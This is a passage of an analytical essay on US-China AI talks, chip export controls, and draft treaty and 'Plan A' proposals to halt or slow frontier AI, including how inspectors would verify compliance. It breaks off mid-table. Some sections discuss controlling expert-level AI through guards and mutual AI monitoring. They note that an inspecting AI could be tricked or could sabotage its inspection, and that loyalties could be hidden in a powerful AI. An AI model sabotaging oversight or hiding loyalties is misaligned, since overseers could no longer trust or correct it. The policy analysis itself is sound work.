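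Harithas suggests that China may be hiding its strengths, for example by disguising data centers as aluminum smelters, and that American officials might learn of a breakthrough one or two years late. This is possible but proves little, since the theory fits whether or not there are signs of a secret project.

The public evidence fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the Chinese government better than the American account of two states racing toward the same goal. But if American developers showed that superintelligence was close, Beijing could decide within weeks to pursue it, and its shortage of chips would then be a firmer constraint than its present priorities.

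These priorities make an agreement easier in some ways and harder in others. A government that does not expect to build superintelligence gives up little by promising not to. But it has less reason to accept foreign inspectors in data centers it wants for ordinary industry, and it may suspect that talk of extreme danger is a pretext for keeping those data centers small.

### Export controls as a way to delay a rival

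In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, along with the tools to make them, and tightened the rules a year later. These export controls are the largest existing attempt to change when a rival country reaches advanced AI. CSIS describes the aim as setting China back as far as possible while industrial policy speeds up the United States.

Chinese developers have said the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a lot of compute to research. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.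 Chan also concluded that the controls had slowed China's progress in the near term.

Nobody knows how much the export controls have slowed China. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it does not show what the gap was before them. It does suggest that the controls have delayed China by no more than the gap of four to seven months, unless Chinese models would otherwise have been ahead.

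Chinese companies have found several ways to soften the effect:

- Smuggling. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with 140,000 as the central figure. That would add about 3 percent to Harithas's total for China, although smuggled chips are usually more powerful than the legal ones.
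- Renting. Chinese companies can use advanced chips in other countries without importing them.
- Efficiency. Chinese developers rely heavily on designs that activate only part of a model for each word and on arithmetic with fewer digits. DeepSeek has also found a way for its models to skip much of the work of comparing each word with all the earlier ones.
- Distillation. A developer can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large campaigns of this kind, and American agencies accused six Chinese companies of it in September, according to Huxiu.

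Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only by a limited amount. He also thinks it does not explain the Chinese developers' success, because they have published innovations that American researchers recognize. To the extent that they depend on distillation, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because its developers would have less to copy.

Chan and Harithas disagree about when the controls matter most. Harithas expects China to cope for now by pooling modified, smuggled and domestic chips, but he expects this to stop working when a single model needs millions of them, which he thinks could happen by 2030. Chan thinks the controls delay China now and may speed up its chip industry later.

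Much depends on whether Chinese chip production can keep up with frontier training. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about four- or fivefold a year. China's wafer target would mean fivefold growth if factories reached it in one year, but only slightly more than a doubling each year if they took two. To keep pace, China would have to reach the target in one year and then repeat that growth, unless better chips made up the difference. If superintelligence arrives before 2030, any shortfall may come too late to matter.

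The United States has meanwhile relaxed some of its chip controls and tightened others. It now lets China buy H200s, a more capable relative of the H100, under license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. By November 24 the United States had blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba.

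The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach, because a government that restricts its rival's access to chips while warning of shared danger gives the rival reason to doubt the warning. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to a fear of losing and expected it to tighten the controls further.

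Self-sufficiency could be the more lasting problem. Each Chinese factory that stops needing American and allied suppliers weakens those countries' control over chips, which a limit on compute would rely on. If Chan is right, the controls gain some months now but make a later regime harder to enforce.

The United States could, however, offer to relax the controls. Xi's conduct at the May summit suggested that Beijing wanted to prevent new ones, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). Washington has not yet made such an offer. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the agenda of the September talks, and the November restrictions came three days before the presidents met again.

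### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

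The first conversation took place on September 20 in New York, where Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were holding trade talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called the conversation the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

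Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Both governments announced two results, a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council kept the term "artificial intelligence" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" in the American text means AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not commit the two governments to discussing machines that surpass human experts.

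Neither announcement defined "incident." Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone," but that it was unclear what would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Huxiu, the two sides had also not settled who would decide whether a threat was serious enough.

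Two days before the New York talks, CNN reported a case that suggests what such a channel might be for. According to Huxiu's account of the report, American intelligence analysts used a chatbot that spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The US military had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has connected the case to the talks.

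As soon as the dialogue was announced, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States would reject "a globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Washington had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

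On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He did not promise a slowdown. A week later, the governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

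Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This is his account, not the text of an agreement. Xi's message was broader, according to a headline in the Chinese outlet Caixin, which said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control and did not mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by November 28 how the military understanding would work.

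It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the exchange. But on November 24, five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session or published a result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.

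None of these understandings limits the size of a training run, the number of chips in a data center or the use of AI to do AI research. They do not require a developer to test a model before releasing it, and they give neither country a right to inspect the other. A company in either country could build superintelligence without violating any of them.

The Shenzhen understanding is also weak within the area it covers. People were involved throughout the cargo ship case and still nearly acted on the chatbot's error. Requiring human involvement does not ensure that the human has the time or evidence to disagree. Gilad Abiri points out in Caixin that the incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful model.

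The talks may still help with a later agreement. Officials who have exchanged testing methods will find it easier to agree on what counts as a dangerous model, and a working channel could prevent a false alarm from turning into an attack. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value each places on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

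### The United Nations and other bodies

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarize the evidence on AI each year without recommending particular policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange views. Neither can restrict AI development. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when 117 countries voted in favor.

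In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasizes cooperation on rules and wider access to AI, especially for poorer countries. At the annual AI conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. Countries that join for greater access to AI are unlikely to want the organization to restrict it, and a limit that excluded the United States would not bind the leading developers.

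Only the UN Security Council has the legal power to impose a limit on every state. It used a similar power in 2004, when it ordered all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face briefed the Council on AI's risks in September 2026. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so it could not limit AI development unless both governments had already decided to accept a limit.

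## How a halt could be enforced without a world government

Any limit on AI would have to begin with an agreement between the United States and China. Two groups have worked out in detail what it could contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would halt progress at the frontier, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes "Plan A", which would slow progress and let superintelligence arrive in 2040. Under either design, states would remain sovereign and enforce the rules on their own companies, while rival states checked that they did.

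### A treaty to halt frontier AI

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either power could veto its decisions. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join without gaining a seat on the Council. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

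The main limits apply to the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, that a developer uses to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
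| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ceiling is low compared with the compute used to train recent models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, but no developer could train a successor at anything near the present scale.

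Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a registered, monitored facility, so that no one could assemble a large data center in secret. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small group outside the system could not easily break the ban.

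Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell one another chips fairly freely, but any sale of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Limits on hardware would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would take about 240 times as much compute today. Members would therefore outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and restrict work on better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular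 uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers or seize its chips, and attack its data centers as a last resort. Members would promise in advance not to retaliate for such attacks. Members could use the same measures against a member that cheated. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, whereas a state that leaves the Chemical Weapons Convention only has to give notice.

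The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the halt to negotiators, but they suggest several: alignment researchers with a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think meeting these conditions could take decades. The Council could relax the rules only if both powers agreed, so neither government could weaken the halt alone, but either could prolong it until the other lost patience and left.

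They do not expect governments to sign such a treaty soon. They imagine a sequence that starts with joint declarations and secure channels between officials. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles these early steps. The two countries would also tell each other about large training runs in advance, which neither government has publicly offered to do.

### Plan A: a ceiling that rises in step

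Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story. Its authors assume that the American government makes wise choices while every other government follows its own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the sequence:

- In the late 2020s, an American president realizes that companies are close to runaway self-improvement and proposes a joint regime to China. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.
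- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move these into data centers that each side's auditors can inspect.
- From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train new models under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
- In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside closely guarded data centers.
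- Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The deal begins with a temporary halt. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its compute and the whole world stops new training runs, probably by restricting chips to running existing models, while the governments negotiate. The plan's last date is also flexible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the pause at expert-level AI could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment.

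Change would still feel fast under Plan A. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent in one year in the early 2030s, and by 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Governments pay everyone else a dividend from the proceeds.

Plan A lets countries keep building data centers, so if the deal collapsed, they would restart the race with far more compute than before. The draft treaty mostly avoids this danger. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence when it signed in 2029 might be only a month away four years later. He therefore wants each power to be able to destroy the other's new data centers. The chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Alternatively, each power could build its data centers where the other could easily seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

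Tom Davidson doubts that this threat would deter anyone. If the United States destroyed China's chips, China would destroy America's, and by then both economies might depend on them. China could gamble that Washington would tolerate a breach to avoid a depression. Kokotajlo replies that the economic damage is intentional, because it stops governments from using the threat in a dispute over tariffs, and that a government facing permanent defeat would accept the damage. He concedes that a breach that seemed only moderately dangerous might go unpunished.

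Davidson would instead freeze the construction of data centers and let algorithms improve. If that deal failed, countries would still need years to build the missing hardware. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but prefers his own version because governments can destroy chips and can't make researchers forget an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of familiar ones to defeat existing safety methods. The draft treaty restricts both hardware and algorithms, but gives up the growth that Plan A promises.

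### Why Plan A's authors prefer delay to a longer halt

Kokotajlo and his colleagues call a full shutdown "Plan S" and take it seriously. Their main objection is that it would not last. Astral Codex Ten cites New START and the Iran deal, and argues that governments should get what they need from an agreement within a decade or two, before it collapses.

Hidden chips are another reason, because a small covert project that could not win in five years might win in thirty if nobody else made progress. Under Plan A, the open projects can move just fast enough to stay ahead of it. They would still need to be careful, because a covert project would probably steal much of what they learned.

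The paper also predicts that chips and algorithms will keep improving despite the deal. Once an ordinary university computer could train a dangerous model, neither government could be sure that the other was complying. Preventing this for many decades might require the authoritarian measures that the thesis about a world state predicts.

Finally, a longer wait has downsides. It would delay AI that matches the best human experts, which could cure diseases and make people much richer. Astral Codex Ten adds that humanity would remain exposed in the meantime to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies this.

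The argument about collapse also counts against Plan A. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections before 2040, and the Iran deal did not survive one. Plan A has an advantage over the draft treaty, because voters and companies would see benefits every year and might defend the arrangement, whereas the treaty's main benefit is preventing a catastrophe.

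The deeper disagreement is over whether AI at the level of top human experts can be controlled. Plan A argues that guards, isolated data centers and AIs that monitor one another could control it, even if it had the wrong goals. Scher and colleagues doubt this. They argue that the first such AIs may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and that anything stronger would be more dangerous to build. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. Someone who thinks expert-level AI is much harder to control than he does should prefer the treaty, even if it seems likely to fail early.

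### How inspectors would check the chips

To enforce a halt, investigators can start by comparing what chip owners declare with the sales records of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the advanced ones. Satellite images and electricity data can help find the largest sites, since a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. For smaller clusters, police would have to rely on reporting laws, customer records, interviews with technicians, and informants.

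Once inspectors find a data center, they can enter it and count the chips. Learning what the chips are doing is harder. In one method, the operator records every job and inspectors rerun a sample to check the records. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were running, too little time remains for a forbidden training run.

"Nearly all" has to mean very close to 100 percent. If 16 H100s take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the run takes about 280,000 chip-hours, which a data center with 10,000 H100s supplies in 28 hours. Its operator could complete a banned run over a month using 4 percent of the chips' time. With 100,000 chips, the operator would need only 0.4 percent.

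Another method makes large training runs physically impractical. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve customers but could not usefully join a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables, but the company could keep its code private.

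Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed what was ready and what was not:

- Inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately.
- Slower connections between groups of chips needed only minor changes to existing technology.
- Engineers could probably design and test a tamper-proof processor that sits beside a chip and checks its work in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips.
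- Repeating a sample of jobs required a data center that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which would be hard to arrange.
- Chips that report their own location needed better protection against owners who want to fake it.

Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they studied would take years to develop. A year later, Scher and colleagues still thought that controls built into the chips and strong enough to resist a competent government were two to five years away. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment for Plan A to take one or two years. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus up to 1 percent of the price of each new data center.

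If the leading developers automate AI research in 2027, even one or two years could be too long to wait for verification devices. A halt would still be possible without them, though more expensive, because on-site inspectors can do much of the same work. The draft treaty also includes a crude fallback of switching off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

### Why research is harder to check

Researchers can test many new ideas on very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Under the draft treaty, the owner of such a cluster would not have to register it.

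Inspectors do have some advantages. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need larger amounts of hardware, which are easier for inspectors to find. The relevant skills are also rare. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development, though a broader count reaches tens of thousands. Most of these specialists would probably obey a law against their work, and investors would leave the field. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

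Scher lists 28 ways to enforce the restrictions and roughly ranks them by their costs and benefits. He ranks whistleblowers first among the measures against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI regime could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Intelligence agencies could look for suspicious hiring or chip rentals, inspectors could interview researchers, and police could pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

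Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would face closer supervision, since they have the skills to break the rules. Outside auditors could work in their offices full time, as federal inspectors have done at American nuclear plants since 1978. An AI could read all of the companies' code and report only signs of forbidden research, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. This would work only if the AI is competent, nobody can trick it, and it does not sabotage the inspection. Scher's list also includes registering sensitive research plans in advance and reviewing papers before publication.

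AI models that do research create a further problem because they are easy to copy and small ones may run on consumer hardware, which makes them harder to find than human scientists. But governments can monitor them more closely than people, because software has no recognized right to privacy. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if this changed, governments would also have to monitor what people asked the models to do. OpenAI's automated research intern and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models have since become capable enough, and that a treaty signed now would need more intrusive monitoring than the 2025 draft provides.

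### Who would be watched

The world-state thesis assumes that an authority would have to watch everyone to enforce a ban. The table shows whom each measure in the two designs would affect.

| Measure | Who is watched | What the watchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chip production | Chip designers, factories and makers of their equipment | How many chips they make and who receives them |
| Chip registers | Owners of more than 16 H100s, including some universities | Where the chips are |
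| Monitoring of chip use | Data-center operators and, indirectly, their customers | What kind of work the chips do |
| Approval of training runs | Developers who exceed 10^22 FLOP | Code and training data |
| Interviews, auditors and employment checks | Thousands or tens of thousands of researchers | What they work on and for whom |
| Limits on publishing and teaching | Anyone who works on a forbidden topic | What they write and teach |
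| Monitoring of requests to AI models | Potentially every user | What people ask AI to do |
| Intelligence gathering and sting operations | Suspects and the people around them | Private messages and finances |

The measures that limit hardware fall mainly on companies. Governments already inspect banks, slaughterhouses and nuclear plants in similar ways without becoming totalitarian.

Researchers would lose much more, because a government would track their jobs, question them about their work and perhaps monitor their computers. People with access to nuclear secrets accept similar restrictions when they choose those careers, but many AI researchers would find that work they already did in public had become a crime. US courts might object to these restrictions. The government has long treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. When a magazine challenged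 this in 1979, the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Strict control of these researchers would spare everyone else from tighter limits on their computers. If research continued and the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to maintain the same degree of control. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach home computers after three and a half to five years. These computers would not necessarily be dangerous by then, because the original limit is deliberately cautious, but enforcing what began as a ban on large data centers could become a reason to search homes.

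The other way enforcement might reach everyone is through monitoring of AI use. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to build biological weapons, and they could also look for forbidden AI research. People would lose real privacy, since they confide in chatbots. The monitoring would still cover much less of life than Bostrom's neck tags, and people could avoid it by not using AI.

Enforcement need not be totalitarian when a halt begins, but it becomes more intrusive the longer the halt lasts and the less the halt slows research. The draft treaty would protect the privacy of billions of people by severely restricting the work of perhaps tens of thousands. This approach fails if a few of them can continue that work in secret.

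### Whether researchers should publish their work

The two designs have opposite rules on publishing research. The draft treaty would make it illegal to publish or teach prohibited research. Plan A would require companies to publish nearly everything that happens in the data centers where they train models, including their methods and the values they try to give their AIs. Only data centers that serve customers would stay private.

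Some critics of Plan A want to let only vetted researchers handle advanced methods and to punish anyone who passes them on, because nobody can withdraw an idea once it is published. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all leading language models, in a public paper in 2017. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that kind could make dangerous AI affordable to people whom no treaty binds.

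Kokotajlo argues that openness makes cheating much harder. An auditor who visits once a month gives a company four weeks to misbehave, and even a permanent auditor can fail to recognize disguised work. If companies published their logs as they worked, rival companies and foreign governments would search them for violations and have good reason to be thorough. Publication would also make it harder for an executive or president to build secret loyalties into a powerful AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* also supports openness because people could find out which developments are frightening and stop them.

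Secrecy would keep a highly efficient algorithm from terrorists but give the two most capable governments a new way to cheat, which advocates of secrecy tend to overlook. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would learn about any such algorithm. Each could then run it in a hidden data center, and neither could trust the other not to.

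Whether a regime should allow AI research to be published depends on how much future progress will need large amounts of compute. If most discoveries help only developers with huge data centers, publication gives outsiders little they can use, and the gain in trust is probably worth it. If a small team could find a method that works on modest hardware, a single paper could end any agreement. The evidence is mixed. Researchers found many past innovations with a few chips, but several of the most important ones help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A regime could publish training logs and safety results but review papers on methods that need far less compute before releasing them. Officials would have to recognize dangerous ideas before the public saw them, and the reviewers would still know those ideas.

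### Countries that stay outside

A halt that covers only the United States and China would last until someone else caught up, which Scher and colleagues think would take a couple of years. They expect most countries to join because only members could buy chips and use AI. Plan A would also give other countries a share of the wealth that AI creates, and they might host data centers. This would give a country like Mongolia, which has no AI industry, influence over the industry elsewhere.

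These inducements should work on countries that depend on imported chips, which is almost all of them. A nuclear power that refused to join would be a harder case. Members could deny it chips, but if it obtained enough of them anyway, they might have to either accept its project or attack a country that could respond with nuclear weapons. The draft treaty makes such an attack lawful among its members, but that doesn't reduce the risk of nuclear retaliation. The members' best protection is to act early, while the country still lacks hardware and sanctions have time to work.

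### Governments that refuse inspectors

Inspections of AI data centers could expose military and commercial secrets, which in Coe and Vaynman's theory is why states refuse them. Scher and colleagues would allow fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. Slow connections between groups of chips also help, since inspectors can check them without reading anyone's code. Plan A deals with commercial secrets more directly, since companies would already have published most of what a spy could steal from their training data centers. American companies might resist the plan partly because they would lose the most from publishing.

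A government may also be unable to prove that it is complying with a halt. Kokotajlo points out that if smugglers have scattered chips across China, Chinese officials may not know where the chips are. American officials would suspect that the missing chips were in a secret project. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, because weak controls encourage smuggling.

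The draft treaty has its own flaw, which is that the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. A member that suspects a secret site can request an inspection, but the host has to admit inspectors, within 24 hours, only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously, and the two countries are the Council's only members. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no such right of refusal, as Scher notes, although no member has ever used the convention's procedure for short-notice inspections.

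Scher and colleagues rely partly on American and Chinese intelligence agencies continuing to investigate independently. A veto would also look suspicious. But the invasion of Iraq showed that suspicion is a poor substitute for inspection. Negotiators could fix the rule by taking away the inspected country's vote, if both powers would accept that.

### Abuse by the two leading powers

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could amend the rules without any other member's consent. They would receive all the information inspectors collect, decide who may buy chipmaking machines, and judge whether an attack on a data center was justified. Other countries might reasonably see this as two powers protecting their lead in the name of safety.

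Scher and colleagues answer that an agreement has to reflect who holds power, and that the present course is worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might command it. The treaty would at least bind the leading powers as tightly as everyone else. Kokotajlo makes a similar case for Plan A, arguing that slower progress would keep any company or country from getting far ahead and that publication would let outsiders see what values developers give their AIs. He worries more about honest mistakes, and most about regulators approving something dangerous.

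The mutual veto protects each of the two powers well against the other. It does less for smaller countries, which could only complain or leave, and leaving would mean surrendering their large clusters. Expanding the Council would help them but would let more governments block an inspection.

The draft treaty also does little to protect citizens from their own governments. It requires each member to create an agency that tracks researchers and punishes forbidden work, but leaves the penalties and the courts to that member. A government that already jails its critics could accuse them of illegal AI research. The treaty would give whistleblowers a right to asylum, but not ordinary researchers facing false charges. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Negotiators could extend the idea to arrests and prosecutions,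 but the governments most likely to abuse the law would also be the most likely to refuse.

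## How long a halt could last before someone breaks it

A halt that works in its first year may not work in its tenth. Better algorithms and chips reduce the hardware that a covert project needs, which makes the project easier to hide. If countries keep building data centers during the halt, a cheater can also catch up faster, which leaves rivals less time to respond. How soon these changes would defeat an agreement depends mostly on whether it restricts research and who controls new chips.

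### How fast the need for compute falls

Scher and colleagues assumed that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. Several other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, including a guess by Amodei, all between roughly threefold and fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of two- to sixfold.

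Analyses of recent models give faster rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compared the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged, and forecast a 20-fold fall for the next year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found a median of about tenfold, with individual estimates from 2- to 400-fold, but calls the method "quite unreliable" because the data are sparse. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives tenfold as its best guess, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

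The fast estimates probably overstate what would happen during a halt. Some models take little compute to train because they learned from a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for about 3 percent of the training compute. Developers couldn't use this method to copy a forbidden model that no one had built.

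Progress in algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs at several sizes. At 10^15 FLOP, modern transformers needed about 6 times less compute than the design they replaced, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP they needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. Much of the measured progress could therefore come from a few old ideas that save more compute as models grow. If so, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

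That evidence is suggestive but limited, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper draws its conclusion about models trained with 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily, and it could help a small project as well as a large one. Threefold and tenfold are reasonable slow and fast cases for a halt that doesn't restrict research.

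### When a banned training run fits on a small cluster

Suppose a dangerous model would take C FLOP to train with today's methods, and a hidden cluster can supply K FLOP in a year. If algorithms cut the need by a factor a each year, and chips improve by a factor h, the run fits on the cluster after

t = log(C / K) / log(a × h) years

Nobody knows C, so the table assumes 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^25 FLOP that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. An H100 running at full speed supplies about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so the run would now need about 32,000 of them for a year. In the cases where chips improve, the table assumes they improve 1.4 times a year, doubling every two years. This is the fast end of the historical trend that Matthew Barnett used.

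The cluster sizes are 1,000, 100 and 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect detection to become uncertain at 1,000 and very difficult at 100, and 16 is the draft treaty's registration limit. The shorter time in each cell assumes that algorithms improve tenfold a year without restrictions, and the longer time assumes threefold.

| What the halt permits | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
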